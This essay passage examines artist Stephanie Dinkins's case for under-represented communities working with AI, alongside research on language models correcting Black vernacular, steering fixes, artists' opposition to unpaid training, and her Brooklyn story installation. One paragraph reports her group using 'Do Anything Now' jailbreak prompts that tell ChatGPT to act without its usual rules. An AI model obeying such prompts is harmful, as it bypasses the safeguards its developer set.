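The selection of material in AI-generated text can also leave things out. In PBS's *Educator Voices* (2023), the librarian Jean Darnell describes asking ChatGPT for a paper on Black history. The paper started with slavery, then briefly covered segregation and the civil rights movement, with the usual mentions of Martin Luther King Jr. and Rosa Parks. Darnell, who thinks of Black people as having "always been scholars, scientists and sage counsel", called it "whitewashed". Lifting a ban on the word "slave" would not have helped, because the paper already included slavery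 but left out most other Black history.

### Black vernacular and the standard form

Dinkins told the Rockefeller Foundation that she and colleagues in the DISCO Network, a group of artists and scholars concerned with race, disability and technology, had tried to get ChatGPT to speak in Black vernacular as authentically as possible. She didn't describe ChatGPT's replies.

Dinkins returned to the subject of language at a Brooklyn panel in autumn 2025, recorded in More Art's *Who Tells the Future?* (2025). She complained that the writing assistant Grammarly polices language and handles nuance poorly. She also said people kept correcting her phrase "future histories" to the singular, and she kept putting the "s" back. The phrase isn't Black vernacular, and the people who changed it were following a rule they had learned long before chatbots. Her complaint is about standardisation in general,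 and she wants systems that can handle a spectrum instead of sorting everything into right and wrong. Another panellist, Olivia McKayla Ross, connected this to software, arguing that grammar rules used to shift with society because people learned them from other people, whereas many writers now get their corrections from an algorithm.

Research on language models supports the complaint. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in Black vernacular, each paired with a version in standard English. In one test, each model was given the first part of a tweet and picked which of two endings fitted better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six picked "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, most models favoured the standard ending even when the opening was in Black vernacular. Microsoft's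 Phi-4 did so 59.9% of the time.

Google's Gemma 3 was the main exception, matching the vernacular in 63.4% of cases. On a separate set of 2,000 pairs it did so in only 42.9%, so this exception may not be reliable. The strongest trigger for the preference was negative concord, the use of two or more negatives to express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". It is a regular part of Black vernacular grammar that schoolteachers have long marked as an error.

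The dialect also affected whether the models labeled posts as positive, negative or neutral. Because translation can alter meaning, the researchers had another model translate each post into standard English and back, and kept only posts whose label was the same before and after the round trip. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts still received a different label in standard English. A company that sorts customer complaints with such a model could misjudge the mood of Black customers because of their grammar.

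Explicitly asking a model for Black vernacular doesn't solve the problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write imitation interviews with Black Americans and compared them with 272 real ones. All three models used habitual "be", as in "he be doing too much", less than half as often as the real speakers. Gemma 2 used "ain't" about three times as often as the real speakers, while GPT-4o mini hardly used it. The content was also stereotyped. The imaginary speakers often had absent fathers and violent neighbourhoods, and some escaped through basketball or the army, though others spoke with pride about Black history. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may write the dialect better.

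Better grammar wouldn't necessarily remove the prejudice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured how strongly ten models from several parts of the world linked dialects with negative adjectives. Nine linked Black vernacular more strongly with negative adjectives in a scenario about a neighbour, and all ten did in one about a roommate.

Dialect can affect pictures too. For *DrawL* (2024), Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues wrote 1,821 pairs of prompts for an early version of Stable Diffusion that differed only in grammar, such as "a man who is going to the store" and "a man who going to the store". The change in grammar shifted the range of skin tones in the pictures. They leave open whether this is harmful or desirable. It could be stereotyping, or it could partly offset the white default for people who write as they speak.

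Fluent Black vernacular from a chatbot may not be welcome. At the Brooklyn panel, the artist Idris Brewster called ChatGPT's attempts at Patois "very weird" and described systems that learn to mimic a community from its data as a form of digital colonialism. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful, and other work in which they wanted to choose when a model uses it. These wishes are compatible, because a writing assistant can leave "Imma" alone without adopting the dialect itself.

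The same study also tested a remedy. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, for each sentence in both dialects. They averaged the differences to get a direction v that points from standard English towards Black vernacular. As the model ran, they added βwv to the activity at four of its layers, where β sets the overall strength and w gives more weight to the layers that matter most. With this change, the models gave vernacular openings vernacular endings 50% to 66% of the time, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points in every model. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which was which, and judged the altered one the better match 73% of the time, against 9.8% for the original. The method requires no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it on open models but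 would need OpenAI's cooperation to use it on ChatGPT.

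## Her case for artists working with the tools

Dinkins has encountered distorted faces, white defaults and blocked subjects, but she still wants artists and under-represented communities to use these systems. She has made her case in pieces, mostly in interviews since 2023. She argues that AI will shape people's lives whether or not they use it, and that without their contribution it will describe them in other people's terms. She also argues that criticism alone changes too little, and that people who take up a tool can adapt it to their needs.

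### The argument, claim by claim

In 2023 Dinkins told TIME that "we simply cannot afford to ignore or be repulsed by AI". Her usual example is criminal sentencing, where software can affect defendants even if they never use a chatbot. She told Hugh Leeman in an autumn 2025 interview for Roborant Review that judges have consulted software that relies on records of earlier cases. Because the courts had already punished Black defendants more heavily, the software carries that bias into new decisions, which she calls a "black tax".

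At More Art's Brooklyn panel, Idris Brewster said the AI bubble was going to burst and that people didn't have to treat AI as a fixed reality. Dinkins had already answered this kind of objection in *Why ideas matter more than how art is created*, an interview with the magazine of the polling company Ipsos. People can talk about stopping AI, she said, but "AI just is", so she has to contend with what it brings. She is right at least that a stock-market crash wouldn't take the software out of the courts. But a defendant gains nothing by telling a chatbot a family story, so her example of the courts is a better reason to learn about AI and campaign for rules than to use it.

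The claim about other people's terms is closer to her own work. She told Scientific American that systems that communities don't "nurture" are probably using "definitions that did not come from the communities being defined". But companies already hold vast amounts of Black people's writing and pictures, which they took from the web without asking. If the problem is how they select, label and filter this material, more stories won't fix it. Researchers steered open models towards Black vernacular without retraining them, which suggests that the models had already learned much of the dialect but weren't producing it.

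Dinkins replies that it matters who tells a story, because what others say about a person often differs from what that person has lived. A photograph with a stranger's caption lacks something that its subject could supply. But she also told Roborant Review that a system "doesn't deserve our data unless it can care for it correctly". Taken literally, that condition would rule out giving stories to most commercial models.

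Her doubts about criticism are harder to reconcile with her other remarks. In a 2023 piece for the Rockefeller Foundation, she asked, "How can criticism alone push the system to act differently?" and worried that protest would distract people from the chance to change AI. But in a 2024 interview in Ipsos' *What the Future*, she said that anyone who had made images over the years could see how companies had "shifted in response to the calls from academics and others". She told Roborant Review much the same in 2025, crediting Black women such as the scholar Ruha Benjamin. The clearest improvements she cites therefore came from criticism, and she names none of similar size that came from contributing data.

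A weaker version of the claim holds. Critics can make a company act, but they can't choose what it does, and it may respond by banning the word "slave". Gains can also be lost, and Dinkins said in 2025 that American politics had made a "U-turn" on inclusion. Critics who know the tools can ask for more precise changes, and researchers could audit the tools for white defaults only by generating thousands of pictures. These are reasons to test the tools, which people can do without giving them new material.

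Her best example of bending a tool is a man she met at a small museum in Senegal. The visitors spoke roughly five languages, and he helped them using Google Translate on a flip phone. He used Google Translate well but didn't change it. Her group's attempts to get Black vernacular out of ChatGPT had a similar limit. The group used "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the chatbot to play a version of itself without its usual rules. OpenAI can block these prompts at any time, so users have less power with ChatGPT than with open models.

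Dinkins makes only a modest claim about how much agency comes from using the tools. "I'm not saying the most agency, but some," she told AI2050, adding that its effect on the system might be indirect. She fears that people who constantly hear that AI will dominate them will stop taking part in society. That is a reason to use the tools even if no company changes a model in response.

### The case for refusing

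In an interview in the same Ipsos issue, Victoria Ekwenuke, marketing inclusion lead at Meta, advises creators from under-represented backgrounds to use AI in the belief that "I'm adding to the algorithm." Her advice is close to Dinkins's, but she works for a company that would benefit from the free help. Companies trained their generators on artists' work without paying for it and now sell a service that competes with those artists. One objection is that anyone who gives them more is doing unpaid product development for firms that owe nothing in return.

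*Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI* (Ware, 2025) reports that organisations representing more than 100,000 artists, illustrators and photographers called in October 2025 for back payment and an end to unauthorised scraping. Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* reports that more than 25,000 people had signed a 2024 petition calling unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to livelihoods. Someone could sign either statement and still use a generator whose maker had paid for its data. The artist Molly Crabapple's 2023 open letter, described in Artnet News' *Molly Crabapple Has Posted an Open Letter by 1,000 Cultural Luminaries*, goes further by asking publishers to restrict AI illustrations.

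The most recent of these statements is a 2026 open letter that musicians' representatives published under the slogan "Say No to Suno", aimed at Suno, a company that generates songs from prompts. Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch Say No to Suno campaign* quotes the letter's complaint that AI slop "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists". Streaming services generally divide a pool of money by share of listening, so each play of a generated song leaves less for everyone else.

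The music business also shows that holding out can work. Suno's rival Udio has settled with Universal and Warner and signed licensing agreements with both. Those companies had rights they could enforce in court, but a person who has given away a family story has little left to bargain with.

Brewster pressed Dinkins on this at the panel. The moderator, the curator Nzinga Simmons, had asked how machines fail to understand Black culture. Dinkins said that people had to "train it back in a way", but then said, "I'm going to equivocate," explaining that she constantly goes back and forth on whether people should do this at all. Brewster asked, "But do they deserve to know?" He added that the exchange isn't always mutually beneficial.

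"I don't think they deserve it, but I think I deserve it," Dinkins replied. She has tried living in other countries and always ends up back in the United States, so taking her "cookies" and leaving isn't a real option. Her answer concerns what she needs from systems she will have to live with anyway, rather than what the companies have earned. It is a good reply to Brewster's question, but she may deserve a system that knows her and still not get one by contributing. A company has her stories as soon as she hands them over, while she benefits only if it uses them as she hopes. She admitted to Roborant Review that she can't guarantee her approach will work.

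Brewster had recently attended a meeting in Paris with 15 computer scientists and 15 humanities scholars. When he mentioned he was working with the Baldwin family's data, he saw "the light" in their eyes and decided he couldn't let them have the data. He hasn't given up on technology, but he increasingly favours local or encrypted systems. Olivia McKayla Ross preferred to avoid such meetings altogether and help create a culture in which building these products is embarrassing.

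Dinkins didn't tell either of them to join her. "I feel like I'm the generation that is to show up," she said, and she didn't want younger people to have to. She was describing a job she had taken on, and she said she often tries to quit. Her position is more modest than the title of her Brooklyn installation, *If We Don't, Who Will?*, suggests.

Other communities have also chosen to work with AI and met similar objections. *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol on AI Art?* (Di Liscia, 2026) reports on a new work that the Yawanawa people of Brazil made with Anadol, an artist known for AI-guided abstractions. Many critics say the technology threatens Indigenous lands and the environment. The Yawanawa can at least hold a named artist to an agreement, unlike people who type their stories into a commercial chatbot.

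### The idea as the art

Dinkins is less troubled than many artists by machines making pictures because, as she told Ipsos, "the concept, the idea, the intellectual question is the art, not the thing." She calls working with AI "surfing." She considers what the technology does and what she does, then tries to combine them into something better than either would have made alone.

Dinkins took an AI image's win in a photography contest to mean that the system could follow the rules of photography well enough to produce what people wanted to see. She suggested that if a machine can follow the rules, talent may come to mean breaking them. She also hoped that AI would loosen the hold of an art market in which a group of buyers decides what an object is worth.

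This view is coherent for a conceptual artist with a university salary, prizes and grants. But an illustrator sells the image itself, and a publisher that wants a book cover doesn't pay separately for the intellectual question behind it. When the interviewer, Kate MacArthur, asked what was wrong with people buying art they liked for $20 instead of $2,000, Dinkins said that artists had always taken from one another and that AI only made this faster and open to everybody. She didn't say how an artist who used to charge $2,000 would earn a living.

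Breaking rules may not protect an artist for long. Dinkins herself told Ipsos that anything unique has to stay out of public digital space "because then we can just clone it". An illustrator has to show work to find clients, so a new style could lose its advantage soon after it appears.

She also expected that whether AI had made something wouldn't matter much in future. The surveys in the same issue gave this view little support at the time. Most people in every age group preferred human-made work in all six kinds of content Ipsos asked about, including illustration, though they may not act on that preference when a cheaper picture looks just as good. No more than 27% of any income or racial group expected artists' pay to become fairer in the next few years.

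### One story's route through the Brooklyn installation

Dinkins tried to put the argument into practice with *If We Don't, Who Will?*, which opened on 25 June 2025 in a yellow shipping container on a plaza in downtown Brooklyn. It closed on 2 November after an extension. According to More Art's project page, its funders included New York's state arts council and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind AI2050.

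A passer-by who spoke Amharic, for example, could contribute by scanning one of the QR codes around the container and opening an app called *The Stories We Tell Our Machines*. ChatGPT drafted translations, which native speakers refined. These were presumably translations of the questions and instructions, since nobody could have corrected each visitor's story as it arrived. Dinkins told Stony Brook University that an imperfect option was better than none and that offering it "honors people".

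The app would then ask her about something like privilege or personal freedom. She could write an answer, record it or talk to one of the artists working in the container. The customised open image model would turn her story into a picture for the outer screens. Screens inside showed the latest contributions, according to *Building on What We Have*, a review by the curator Cindy Rucker in Arte Fuse. She might not have recognised her story in the picture. Simmons said at the panel that the pictures left her wondering how her story fitted in, and compared the effect to jazz.

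Dinkins had adjusted the system to favour Black and brown perspectives. Rucker reports that she trained it to recognise Black vernacular and gave it Roy DeCarava's photographs of Black life. DeCarava died in 2009, so only his estate could have agreed to this, and Rucker doesn't say whether it did. Permission matters here because the project offers an alternative to taking people's work without asking.

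In *FAQs and Glossary*, Dinkins (2025) promises to strip identifying information from each story before it enters the system. The stories go into a "data commons", a shared collection for training experimental models, and she says none of this is for commercial use. She invites people to share only what they feel good about releasing to the world. These terms of consent are much clearer than those on which most people's photographs entered the training data of commercial generators. But a story can identify its teller without a name, for example by describing the only Black family on a street. The FAQ also doesn't explain how someone could withdraw a story later, which would be difficult once nobody knew whose it was.

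A companion exhibition in California made consent less explicit. *Data Trust*, for which Dinkins had community stories encoded in DNA and placed in plants, included telephones that visitors could use to talk to one another or to AI. ICA San José's *Data Trust FAQ* (2026) explains that the system automatically transcribed these conversations and added them, without names, to the dataset. Visitors could have contributed without deciding to, unless a sign or staff member explained this first.

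Both FAQs answer the environmental objection by saying that the project's models are "intentionally small". This is fair for the customised parts, but the project also relied on ChatGPT and on an image model that others had trained at much greater scale.

### The planned dataset and BLK-Assist

Dinkins wants the stories to reach far beyond Brooklyn. In October 2025 she was working with staff and students at Stony Brook to start turning them into an open dataset. In the March 2026 issue of Scientific American, this was still "the next step": a dataset that others could use to train or fine-tune their systems. She was starting to ask computer scientists how to build one without spoiling the stories. She doesn't appear to have released it by early December 2026, so the stories are very unlikely to have changed any widely used model yet.

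Her promise to contributors may also keep their stories out of most widely used models, because companies make most of these models and she has said that the stories aren't for commercial use. A non-commercial licence would keep that promise but exclude those companies. Allowing commercial use would require new consent, which she can't easily get from people whose names she has removed.

Artists can change a private copy of a model much more easily. In *BLK-Assist*, Grimes and Harrison (2026) describe tools they built around the work of one artist, Adam Dryden, who makes intricate geometric drawings. Despite the name, the project has nothing to do with Black art. One tool sketches ideas in Dryden's style, another makes transparent elements for collages, and a third enlarges finished work to mural size.

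For the sketching tool, Grimes and Harrison fine-tuned Flux.1-dev, a downloadable image model from the company Black Forest Labs, on only 75 full pictures and 25 close-ups. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If W is one of the model's large grids of numbers, LoRA learns two much thinner grids, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. A 3,000 by 3,000 grid has nine million numbers. With the short sides of B and A set to 32, as Grimes and Harrison chose, B and A would together have 192,000, or about 2% as many. They trained the model on their own computer to keep Dryden's archive private.

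BLK-Assist supports Dinkins's claim that people can adapt a tool to their needs, at least for the style of one artist who had expert help and a powerful workstation. Grimes and Harrison haven't released the models or tested the method with other artists. Dryden keeps his data and the benefit, which answers much of Brewster's objection, but Flux is unchanged for everyone else.

Grimes and Harrison say that training only on Dryden's work "entirely sidesteps" the dispute over scraped data. That is true of the part they added but not of Flux, which Black Forest Labs had already trained on pictures that Dryden didn't choose. They also argue that a shortage of good enough pictures makes it hard to copy another artist's style without consent. But their own tool needed 100 images, and many working illustrators have more than that on their websites.
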